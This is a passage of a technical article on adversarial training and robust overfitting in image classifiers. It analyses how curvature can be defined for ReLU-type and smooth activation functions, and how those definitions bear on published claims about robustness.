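# Measures of curvature and sharpness for non-smooth neural networks, and their bearing on robust overfitting

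## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and three kinds of curvature

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed scalar function, the activation function σ, to every sum. Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes, and for smooth functions the second derivative measures it. ReLU, the most familiar activation, is not smooth because it consists of two straight lines that meet in a kink at zero. Its second derivative does not exist at the kink and is zero everywhere else, so comparing the curvature of ReLU networks requires a substitute for the second derivative.

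Much of the interest in these substitutes comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) altered very slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. The main defence is to train on altered inputs. Past a certain point, however, more of this training makes the network less robust on new images, a known defect called robust overfitting. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) argued that an activation function with low curvature largely cures this defect, even if the function has a kink. Judging that claim requires care in defining both curvature and a cure.

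### The training objective and the attack inside it

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training puts a second search inside the first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form, which for a finite training set reads

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ ) ]

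Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the network, (xᵢ, yᵢ) for a training image and its label, and ℓ for the loss. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, chosen from the allowed set Δ. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small.

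Usually Δ contains every δ whose entries are all at most ε in size (a bound in the ℓ∞ norm), where ε is called the budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks generally receive these values rescaled to between 0 and 1. This budget therefore lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range, each in whichever direction does the most damage.

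Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack begins at a random perturbation inside the budget and repeats a short update:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at the current perturbed image.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each colour value by a fixed step α in that direction, so that the loss goes up.
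3. Clip any entry of the perturbation that now exceeds ε back to ε (or −ε). This is the projection.

If the current perturbation of a colour value is +7/255 and the step is 2/255, a positive gradient moves the perturbation to +9/255, and the projection returns it to +8/255. A negative gradient moves it to +5/255, which needs no clipping. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps for each batch of training images; ten is also common. After the attack, the training procedure takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, using the perturbed images as data. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), adversarial training takes an order of magnitude more computation than ordinary training.

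Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights with the gradient taken at the worst-case perturbation, because it implies that this gradient gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable function, and Mądry and colleagues point out that ReLU networks violate this assumption because they have kinks. They also note that PGD finds only approximate maxima. The adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

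### Why AutoAttack is a stricter test than PGD

Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack is part of the definition because attacks such as PGD can miss perturbations within the budget that would fool the network. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under worst-case perturbations.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to a few causes, including its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to plateau early, and extra iterations then add little. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves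 PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant changes none of its decisions, but on one published defence this alone restored the gradients and made PGD far more effective.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

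Croce and Hein tried this on 49 published deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. In 13 cases it was more than ten percentage points lower. The correction is smaller for properly done adversarial training, but the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues still dropped from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. A one-point difference between two networks under PGD therefore doesn't settle which is more robust.

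### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer than necessary does little harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that it does more harm in adversarial training. They replicated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and recorded the robust error (the share of images misclassified under a ten-step PGD attack) throughout training. They cut the learning rate, which scales each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

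There is no sign of robust overfitting during the first hundred epochs. Right after the first learning-rate cut, robust test error drops sharply to its lowest value, 43.2%. It then rises to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error keeps falling. The additional training therefore lowers robust test accuracy by 8.2 percentage points.

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. Under ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell between the best and final checkpoints by 6.6 points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 6.7 on CIFAR-100, and 22.8 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The decline closely follows the cut in learning rate, but smoother schedules did not prevent it. They produced smoother curves that still overfitted, and their best robust accuracy was lower than with the abrupt cut. Widening the network improved robust accuracy overall, but a significant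 gap between the best and final checkpoints remained at every width.

Early stopping, which means saving checkpoints during training and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, worked best. With 1,000 training images held out, a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) reached 46.9% robust test error, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen using the test set itself. None of the regularisation and augmentation methods tested beat this when trained to the end. Only adding extra unlabelled images and also stopping early gave a clear improvement.

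Early stopping also explains much of the apparent progress in the earlier literature. TRADES, a more elaborate training method, had reported 43.4% robust error, which people took for a real algorithmic advance. Plain PGD training, stopped early and measured with the same architecture and attack, reached 42.3%.

But early stopping often loses some accuracy on unaltered images, which can keep rising after robust accuracy has peaked. In the ReLU network that Singla and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the most robust checkpoint classified 81.62% of clean images correctly and the final one 83.73%. A method that eliminated robust overfitting would let practitioners keep both the peak robust accuracy and the higher clean accuracy, which is a large part of why people still look for one.

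Researchers are still trying to explain robust overfitting. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, call adversarial training the most effective empirical defence but say it often suffers from robust overfitting. They attribute the problem to training images that a given architecture cannot learn robustly, because fitting them anyway forces the network to memorise noise. They trained 60 ResNet-18 models by six different methods and found 5,217 training images that every model misclassified, even at its most robust epoch. For a much larger network the number was 1,559. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, list several other explanations, among them stability and the complexity of the function a robust classifier must represent, and treat robust generalization as a persistent difficulty. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026)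 reports faster early progress with Muon, a recent alternative to standard gradient descent, but robust overfitting still appeared in several runs, and the practical advice is again to stop early based on a robust validation score.

Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, which occurs in adversarial training that uses a single-step attack to save compute. In catastrophic overfitting, the network abruptly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while staying robust to the single-step one. In the run that *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* examines, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% over 75 batches. Robust overfitting is slower and also occurs in training against strong multi-step attacks. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that the two share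 a tendency to over-memorise particular training patterns, while acknowledging that researchers typically regard them as distinct.

### Gap, drop and accuracy

Papers on robust overfitting report several quantities that are easy to confuse. The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data. Theoretical papers usually define it through losses, as the expected robust loss on new data minus the average robust loss on the training set. The best-to-final drop, the direct measure of robust overfitting, is test robust accuracy at the best checkpoint minus its value at the end of training. Someone deploying the classifier presumably cares about robust accuracy itself.

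Some invented numbers show how far these can come apart. All are percentages under the same attack.

| Network | Training accuracy, end | Test accuracy, best | Test accuracy, end | Gap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 52 | 48 | 37 | 4 |
| B | 57 | 48.5 | 48 | 9 | 0.5 |
| C | 85 | 54 | 53 | 32 | 1 |

B ends up exactly as robust as A on new images, although its gap is three quarters smaller and it has almost no drop. The gap is smaller only because B does worse on its training data, and the drop is smaller because B's peak is lower. With early stopping, B is the worse choice, at 48.5% against A's 52%. Network C is the most robust of all, although its gap is almost as large as A's.

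The gap at the end of training equals the drop plus the distance between final training accuracy and the best test accuracy. Anything that prevents a network from fitting its training data will shrink that distance, whether or not it helps on the test set. Network B is invented, but Singla and colleagues measured a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 when they replaced ReLU with a smooth activation.

### The common activation functions

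Write z for a neuron's weighted input, sigmoid(z) for 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and Φ and φ for the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. The activations that recur in this literature are these:

| Activation | σ(z) | Slope σ′(z) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 for z < 0; 1 for z > 0 |
| LeakyReLU | z for z ≥ 0; kz for z < 0 | k for z < 0; 1 for z > 0 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^z) | sigmoid(z) |
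| SiLU (or Swish) | z · sigmoid(z) | sigmoid(z) · [1 + z · (1 − sigmoid(z))] |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | Φ(z) + z · φ(z) |

ReLU, LeakyReLU, Softplus, SiLU and GELU all have a slope of 1, or very close to it, for large positive inputs. For large negative inputs the slope is about 0, except for LeakyReLU, where it is a constant k that the designer chooses. The functions differ in how the slope changes between these extremes. The slopes of ReLU and LeakyReLU jump at zero. Softplus's slope rises steadily and stays between 0 and 1. The slopes of SiLU and GELU go slightly outside that range, from about −0.10 to 1.10 for SiLU and from about −0.13 to 1.13 for GELU.

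The peak curvature of an activation, max |σ″|, is the fastest rate at which its slope changes. It has no finite value at a kink, so Singla and colleagues instead use the difference between LeakyReLU's two slopes, |1 − k|. They also use the PSwish family, z · sigmoid(βz), in which β controls how tight the bend is. Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, and the curve approaches ReLU as β grows.

### Three surfaces that can bend

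So far, curvature has meant the curvature of σ, a one-variable function that the designer fixes before training. Researchers also measure the curvature of two functions of many variables. The first is the network's output (or its loss) as a function of the input, with the weights fixed. Its matrix of second derivatives, the input Hessian, matters for attacks because it determines how quickly the attacker's gradient changes within the perturbation budget. The second is the training loss as a function of the weights, with the data fixed. People usually call strong curvature in this function sharpness and weak curvature flatness.

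A single neuron shows how these kinds of curvature relate. Let f(x) = v · σ(w · x), with one input x and two weights v and w. The second derivative is v · w² · σ″(wx) with respect to the input x, and v · x² · σ″(wx) with respect to the weight w. Both contain the activation's curvature σ″, multiplied by the squared weight in the first and the squared input in the second.

Softplus has a peak curvature of 1/4, so with v = w = 1, the output's largest second derivative with respect to the input is 0.25. Suppose an activation with a tenth of that peak curvature replaces softplus, and w grows to 10 during training with v still 1. The largest second derivative is now 0.025 × 100 = 2.5, ten times what it was with softplus, even though the new activation is flatter.

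The curvature of the loss over the weights can differ even more from the other two kinds. If the activation is σ(z) = z, which has no curvature, the network becomes f(x) = v · w · x. This is a straight line in x, so the output has no curvature over inputs either. But the output is curved as a function of the weights, because it contains the product v · w, and the loss function adds more curvature.

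For a two-layer network with first-layer weight matrix W₁ and second-layer weights w₂, Singla and colleagues write the input Hessian as W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁, where ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. They use it to suggest that a more curved activation yields a larger input Hessian and hence less robustness. The formula supports this if the weights are held fixed. They present the argument as intuition and don't prove a monotonic relation. In their adversarially trained ResNet-18 models, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, which measures curvature in the most strongly curved direction, was larger for the more curved smooth activations. Because the formula doesn't limit the size of W₁, this result is evidence about the weights that training reached in those runs.

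## The slope difference as a measure of an activation's curvature

Comparing the curvature of ReLU and SiLU requires a measure of how much each function bends, independent of the network's weights. For SiLU, this measure comes from the second derivative. For ReLU and LeakyReLU, some researchers treat the curvature as infinite and others use the jump in slope, and the choice changes which activations count as strongly curved.

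### The second derivative at a kink

LeakyReLU's slope is constant on each side of zero (k on the left, 1 on the right), so σ″ = 0 on both sides. To estimate σ″ at zero, we can subtract the slope at a small distance h to the left from the slope at the same distance to the right, then divide by 2h. This difference quotient equals (1 − k)/(2h). For ReLU, where k = 0, it is 5 at h = 0.1, 50 at h = 0.01 and 500 at h = 0.001. It grows without limit as h shrinks, so the second derivative doesn't exist at zero.

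The total change in slope stays finite, though. For a smooth function, the integral of σ″ from −h to h equals σ′(h) − σ′(−h). For LeakyReLU to obey the same rule, the integral would have to equal 1 − k for every h, however small. No ordinary function that is zero except at one point can do this, because its integral is zero. Mathematicians therefore use a distribution, an object that they define through its integrals against smooth test functions. Take any smooth function g that vanishes far from zero. Integration by parts gives

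∫ σ″(z) g(z) dz = −∫ σ′(z) g′(z) dz = −k·g(0) + g(0) = (1 − k)·g(0)

So σ″ acts as a point mass of size 1 − k at zero, usually written (1 − k)·δ, where δ is the Dirac delta, a unit mass at a single point. Unser (2018), in *A representer theorem for deep neural networks*, gives the ReLU case, where the second derivative is δ, and extends it to any piecewise linear activation, whose second derivative has a point mass at each kink equal to the jump in slope there.

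### What automatic differentiation returns

Automatic differentiation, which PyTorch and similar libraries use to compute derivatives, misses this point mass. It breaks a program into elementary operations and combines their known derivatives with the chain rule. ReLU's first derivative is a step from 0 to 1. The derivative of that step is 0 on both sides of the kink, and the library returns 0 at the kink as well.

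Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, write this rule as σ″(0) := 0 and stress that it is a computational convention, not a second derivative in the classical sense or in that of Clarke's calculus, which extends derivatives to functions with kinks. They add that existing theory of non-smooth differentiation doesn't guarantee in general that second derivatives computed this way are correct.

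Choosing another finite value for σ″ at the kink wouldn't help, because a single point contributes nothing to an integral and a neuron's input almost never equals exactly zero. Integrating the library's σ″ from −1 to 1 gives every LeakyReLU a curvature of 0, the same as a straight line, although its slope rises by 1 − k.

In *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning*, Rowan (2025) traced a practical failure to the missing mass. Rowan trained a network of 50 ReLU neurons to solve a simple differential equation by minimising an energy. The energy contains only the network's first derivative with respect to position, which ReLU networks have almost everywhere. But training also needs the gradient of the energy with respect to the weights, and some terms in that gradient contain ReLU″ because they differentiate the network twice, once by position and once by a weight.

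Training with PyTorch's gradients produced a jagged, inaccurate solution, although the network fitted the correct solution well when trained on it directly. When Rowan started the energy minimisation from that good fit, the updates pushed the network back to the same inaccurate solution. Rowan also worked out the derivatives of a one-neuron example by hand, and they matched PyTorch's except for the spike at the kink, which PyTorch left out. Estimating the gradient by finite differences, by moving each weight up and down by 0.001 and comparing the energies, gave a lower energy and a more accurate solution. So did replacing ReLU with its square, whose slope has no jump.

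Ordinary adversarial training doesn't have this problem because its loss contains no derivatives of the network, so the weight updates need only first derivatives. The problem arises when someone measures curvature or penalizes gradients. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) gives an example with β-GELU, the function z·Φ(βz), which approaches ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative at zero grows in proportion to β, but is large only within a distance of about 1/β from zero. With a gradient penalty, accuracy fell as β grew and ended up below ReLU's, even though the two functions were by then almost identical. Accuracy didn't fall this way without the penalty. The paper attributes the difference from ReLU to the second derivative at zero, which standard ReLU code sets to 0.

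Theorists often make the same choice explicitly. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) writes out the second derivatives with their Dirac terms, then considers only weights for which no data point lies exactly on a kink, so every Dirac term is 0. This is valid at those weights, but the resulting matrix doesn't show how close the nearest kink is or how large its jump would be.

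### How researchers define an activation's curvature

Singla and colleagues measure the curvature of smooth activations by max σ″ and note that this isn't the standard definition. In geometry, the curvature of a graph is |σ″| / (1 + σ′²)^(3/2), which for softplus at zero is about 0.18, while σ″ is 0.25. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) also use the maximum second derivative and call ReLU's curvature infinite. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) use max |σ″| instead. The two measures agree for the common smooth activations, because their sharpest bend is the upward one near zero. GELU's second derivative, for example, reaches 0.798 but never drops below −0.108.

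LeakyReLU gets different treatment in different papers. Yu and colleagues list it as infinite, along with ReLU. Singla and colleagues use |1 − k| and call it the "approximate" curvature. They tested five values of k:

| k | Output at z = −1 | Slope difference, \|1 − k\| | Peak curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | ∞ |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | ∞ |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | ∞ |
| 0 (ReLU) | 0 | 1.0 | ∞ |
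| −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | ∞ |

With k = −0.2 the function turns back up to the left of zero, so the two arms make a sharper angle than ReLU's.

Singla and colleagues don't derive the slope difference |1 − k| from their definition of curvature for smooth functions, and no such derivation is possible. That definition uses the maximum of σ″, whereas the slope difference is the integral of σ″, which equals the size of the point mass at the kink. The word "approximate" wrongly suggests that the two are estimates of the same quantity.

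### Area and height

The peak curvature of PSwish, z·sigmoid(βz), is β/2. Its slope goes from 0 at the far left to 1 at the far right for every positive β, so changing β changes the peak curvature but not the total slope change, which is always 1. The first column of this table lists the values of β that Singla and colleagues used, and the last gives the change in slope, by direct calculation, when a neuron's input moves from −0.5 to 0.5.

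| β | Peak curvature | Total slope change | Slope change from −0.5 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 1.05 |
| ReLU | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

For small β, the bend is wide enough that the input stays inside it as it moves, and peak curvature times distance approximates the change in slope well. At β = 10, this product is 5, but the slope changes by only about 1. The input has crossed the entire bend, so the difference depends on the total change in slope across the bend and no longer on how sharp the bend is. Some values are slightly above 1 because PSwish's slope rises past 1 before settling there.

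The better measure therefore depends on how far neuron inputs move compared with the width of the bend. This may help explain why SiLU and LeakyReLU with k = 0.5 could behave alike in training. SiLU has a peak curvature of 0.5 and LeakyReLU an infinite one, but when the input moves from −0.5 to 0.5, their slopes change by 0.48 and 0.5 respectively.

It also means that Singla and colleagues' two series of experiments vary different properties of the activation. Raising β in PSwish sharpens the bend without altering the total slope change, while changing k in LeakyReLU alters the total slope change and the peak curvature stays infinite. If both series affect robust overfitting in the same way, the results are evidence about two properties, and a further argument is needed to show that the effects have a single cause.

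One can bring the two measures together by rounding off the kink. Write softplus_α(z) for (1/α)·ln(1 + e^(αz)), a softplus that hugs ReLU more closely as α grows. Then

σ(z) = k·z + (1 − k)·softplus_α(z)

is a smooth version of LeakyReLU. Its slope is k + (1 − k)·sigmoid(αz), which rises from k to 1. Its second derivative is largest at zero, where it equals (1 − k)·α/4. The factor α/4 also appears in Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2025), in *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery*, as the bound on how fast the slope of softplus_α can change.

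At a fixed α, peak curvature is proportional to the slope difference |1 − k|, so both measures rank LeakyReLUs in the same order. If α varies, the rankings can differ. For example, a LeakyReLU with k = 0.5 and α = 20 has half the slope difference of one with k = 0 and α = 4 (0.5 against 1), but a higher peak curvature (2.5 against 1). The slope covers the middle 80% of its rise over a distance of about 4.4/α, which is 0.22 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Ranking by |1 − k| is therefore equivalent to ranking by peak curvature only if we assume that all the kinks are rounded to the same width.

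Smoothing is common in practice, and it brings the same dependence. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) replaces ReLU with softplus when analysing a trained network, without changing the weights, because ReLU's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. A sharper softplus would match the trained network more closely but also produce higher curvature peaks. Tsikouras and colleagues smooth ReLU so that they can apply a theorem about smooth networks, and the step size the theorem allows shrinks in proportion to 1/α. No value of α turns the smoothed network into the ReLU network while keeping its second derivatives bounded.

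If a neuron's inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average of σ″ over them stays finite as α goes to infinity, even though the peak grows without limit. The average is about 0.21 for ordinary softplus and 0.39 for softplus_α with α = 10, and it approaches 0.40, while the peak rises from 0.25 to 2.5 between the same two functions. The limiting average is the density of the inputs at zero times the slope difference, so for a smoothed LeakyReLU it is (1 − k)·0.40. Automatic differentiation on the unsmoothed function gives 0 at every sampled input, so its average is also 0. The slope difference is a much more sensible estimate of the curvature over a typical batch of inputs than either 0 or infinity.

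In some activations, a single parameter affects both the total slope change and the peak second derivative. Dai and colleagues propose PSSiLU, which is z·(sigmoid(az) − b)/(1 − b) with parameters a and b. Both parameters affect curvature, although they describe a as the control for curvature and b as the control for behaviour on negative inputs. The far-left slope is −b/(1 − b), so the total slope change is 1/(1 − b), and the second derivative at zero is a/(2(1 − b)). With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the slope change is 1.43 and the peak second derivative is 0.71, compared with 1 and 0.5 for SiLU. We therefore can't tell from a result obtained by varying b which of the two increases was responsible.

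### Total variation, and how the common activations compare

The total slope change can miss curvature because upward and downward bends cancel. For example, the slope of a ReLU capped at 6 goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so its total change is 0, even though the function has two kinks as sharp as ReLU's. Adding up the absolute sizes of the bends avoids this. For a smooth activation, this gives ∫ |σ″(z)| dz, and for a piecewise linear one, it gives the sum of the absolute jumps in slope. This quantity is called the total variation of the slope, or the second-order total variation TV⁽²⁾. For LeakyReLU, which has a single kink, it equals |1 − k|.

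Unser used TV⁽²⁾ to let a network learn the shapes of its activations along with its weights. The training objective includes a penalty proportional to the TV⁽²⁾ of every activation. Unser proved that if this problem has a solution, it has one in which every activation is piecewise linear, with at most M − 2 kinks for M training examples. The penalty favours few kinks and is zero for a straight line, but it doesn't favour gentle bends over abrupt ones. If an activation's slope rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, its TV⁽²⁾ is exactly 1, whether the rise is gradual, as in softplus, or a single jump, as in ReLU. *Controlled Learning of Pointwise Nonlinearities in Neural-Network-Like Architectures* (2024) keeps the penalty and adds limits on the smallest and largest slope, which TV⁽²⁾ alone does not set.

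Most of the usual smooth activations have the form σ(z) = z·h(z), where h is an S-shaped function, which makes them easier to compare on all three measures. The second derivative is then 2h′(z) + z·h″(z), which equals 2h′(0) at zero. This is 2 for LiSHT, z·tanh(z). For GELU it is twice the normal density at zero, or 0.798, and for SiLU it is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

Mish is σ(z) = z·h(z), where h(z) = tanh(softplus(z)), and published values for its maximum second derivative differ. At zero, softplus equals ln 2 and has slope 1/2. Since tanh(ln 2) = 0.6, h′(0) = (1 − 0.6²) × 1/2 = 0.32 and σ″(0) = 2h′(0) = 0.64. The maximum of σ″ is about 0.644, near z = −0.09. Yu and colleagues print 0.362, which can't be the maximum because σ″ is already 0.64 at zero. The correct value agrees with Singla and colleagues, who rank Mish as more curved than SiLU, whereas 0.362 would make it less curved.

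Calculating the total variation requires the minimum and maximum of the slope. For GELU, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a minimum of roughly −0.13 at z = −√2 and a maximum of roughly 1.13 at z = √2. As z increases, the slope falls by 0.13, rises by 1.26 and then falls by 0.13, so the total variation is about 1.52. The same calculation gives the total variation for the other smooth activations.

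| Activation | Peak curvature | Total slope change | Total variation of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 2 | 2.80 |
| GELU | 0.798 | 1 | 1.52 |
| Mish | 0.644 | 1 | 1.40 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Softplus | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| LeakyReLU, k = 0.5 | ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

ReLU is the most curved of these activations by peak curvature and among the least curved by total variation. GELU, Mish, SiLU, softplus and ReLU all have the same total slope change, so that measure can't explain any difference among them. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Singla and colleagues, ReLU's robust generalization gap fell between those of LiSHT and GELU, but none of the three measures ranks ReLU between those two. Placing smooth and kinked activations on a single scale of curvature requires another measure, such as the slope change over a typical movement of a neuron's input.

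### Rescaled weights can absorb peak curvature

Peak curvature also depends on the units in which one measures a neuron's input. From the definition of PSwish,

PSwish_β(z) = z·sigmoid(βz) = SiLU(βz)/β

PSwish with β = 10 is SiLU with its input multiplied by ten and its output divided by ten. A neuron's weights can do the same scaling. If w is the incoming weight and v the outgoing one, then v·PSwish₁₀(w·x) equals (v/10)·SiLU(10w·x) for every x. The peak curvature is 5 for PSwish₁₀ and 0.5 for SiLU, but the two neurons compute the same function of x, with the same second derivatives.

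Replacing PSwish_β with SiLU in every hidden layer of a deep network leaves the network's function unchanged if one multiplies the first layer's weights and all the hidden layers' biases by β and divides the output layer's weights by β. The other weights and the output layer's bias stay the same, and each hidden value becomes β times what it was. The same argument covers any family of the form g(αz)/α, including the three that Yu and colleagues use to vary peak curvature: softplus_α, PSwish, and z times the derivative of PSwish. At the same α, their peak curvatures are α/4, α/2 and α.

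Low peak curvature therefore doesn't restrict what a network can represent, because for any network with a sharp PSwish there is one with a gentle PSwish that gives the same output on every input. If the choice of β affects robustness, it must do so by changing which function the network learns, and at least three parts of the training procedure can cause this.

The starting weights are one of them. Practitioners scale them so that neuron inputs have a spread of roughly 1, whatever the value of β. With β = 10, most inputs then fall outside the bend, where the function is nearly straight with a slope close to 0 or 1. With β = 0.5, nearly all fall inside it. Training can change this, but only by moving the weights some distance from their starting values.

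Normalization has a similar effect. ResNets contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each neuron's input to a standard spread over the current batch and then multiply it by a learned factor. Making the preceding weights ten times larger doesn't change the layer's output, because the rescaling cancels the increase. The learned factor can still absorb β, but it typically starts at 1 and has to grow to do so.

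Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, penalizes the sum of their squares. A PSwish₁₀ neuron with w = v = 1 has a sum of 2, while the SiLU neuron that computes the same function has weights of 10 and 0.1 and a sum of 100.01. For a single neuron, weight decay therefore penalizes a sharp bend far more with SiLU. The effect is weaker in a deep network without normalization, where only the first layer's weights and the hidden layers' biases have to grow.

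Unser dealt with the same ambiguity when designing the TV⁽²⁾ penalty. A factor can move freely between the weights and the activation, so a penalty on the activation alone is easy to reduce by shifting the factor into the weights. Unser therefore fixed the length of every neuron's weight vector at 1. Singla and colleagues impose no such constraint. They train with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and their results for different values of β apply to that setting. Any range of peak curvature recommended as best, including the one Yu and colleagues propose, also depends on the training setting. It could change with a different initial scale or a different treatment of the learned factors in normalization.

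### A small slope difference makes LeakyReLU nearly linear

Rescaling the weights can't change k. For any positive number c, LeakyReLU(c·z) = c·LeakyReLU(z), so multiplying the input by ten just multiplies the output by ten, and the two slopes stay in the ratio of k to 1. In this respect the slope difference is a sturdier measure than peak curvature. What it measures becomes clear when one splits the function into a straight line and an absolute value:

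LeakyReLU(z) = (1 + k)/2 · z + (1 − k)/2 · |z|

For positive z the two coefficients add up to 1, and for negative z the first minus the second is k. All of the non-linearity is in the second term, whose coefficient is half the slope difference. At k = 1 that coefficient is zero, and a network made of such neurons and ordinary weighted sums reduces to a single linear map plus a constant. Unser's penalty, if strong enough, also removes every kink and reduces the entire network to this form.

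At the tested values of k, how close the activation is to linear depends on the inputs. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the two terms are uncorrelated, so we can calculate the share of the neuron's output variance that comes from the linear term.

| k | Coefficient of z | Coefficient of \|z\| | Variance from the linear term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 90% |
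| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 86% |
| 0 (ReLU) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 73% |
| −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 55% |

Of the values of k that Singla and colleagues tested, 0.5 gives the lowest "approximate" curvature, and it makes a neuron nearly linear. A network of such neurons may well be harder to fit to its training data, and have a smaller robust generalization gap for that reason alone.

Yu and colleagues similarly describe smooth activations with a low peak as nearly linear and short of expressive power. SiLU does have a larger linear share than ReLU on standard normal inputs, about 80% compared with 73%. But larger weights can reduce SiLU's share, and multiplying its inputs by ten brings it close to ReLU's. The share for a LeakyReLU neuron with k = 0.5 stays at 96% however large its weights become.

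It takes a second neuron to get around this. Writing L for LeakyReLU with slope k, one can check both signs of z to confirm that

ReLU(z) = [ L(z) + k·L(−z) ] / (1 − k²)

With k = 0.5, two LeakyReLU neurons with outgoing weights of 4/3 and 2/3 reproduce one ReLU neuron exactly. A LeakyReLU network with twice as many neurons in each layer can thus represent everything the ReLU network can. This guarantee does not hold at equal width, and the experiments with LeakyReLU keep the width fixed.

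The same split applies to the smooth activations and complicates the comparison between LiSHT and SiLU. Since sigmoid(z) = 1/2 + tanh(z/2)/2,

SiLU(z) = z/2 + LiSHT(z/2)

LiSHT is a rounded absolute value with no linear term, the smooth counterpart of k = −1. SiLU is the same curve stretched to twice the width, plus a straight line of slope 1/2. LiSHT's peak curvature is four times SiLU's. A factor of two comes from the difference in width, which weights could undo. The other factor of two comes from the total slope change, which is 2 for LiSHT and 1 for SiLU. Rescaling one neuron's input and output cannot undo this difference without also changing the neuron's slopes far from zero. Comparing these two activations therefore varies sharpness and linearity together.

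## Measuring input curvature when the network is piecewise linear

The slope difference and the peak curvature describe a single neuron, but an attacker changes the image, which affects the loss through the entire network. The argument that low curvature makes a network robust is therefore about the input Hessian. Most later work takes this argument from *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues, 2019). It relies on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for a ReLU network, so applying it to such a network requires a different measurement.

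### The bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss near an image x by a quadratic function,

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

where r is the perturbation, g the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and H the input Hessian. The classifier makes a mistake once the loss reaches a threshold t. Let c = t − ℓ(x) be the margin that remains, ν ≥ 0 the largest eigenvalue of H, and u the eigenvector that belongs to it. The smallest perturbation r\* that reaches the threshold then satisfies

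(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r\*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

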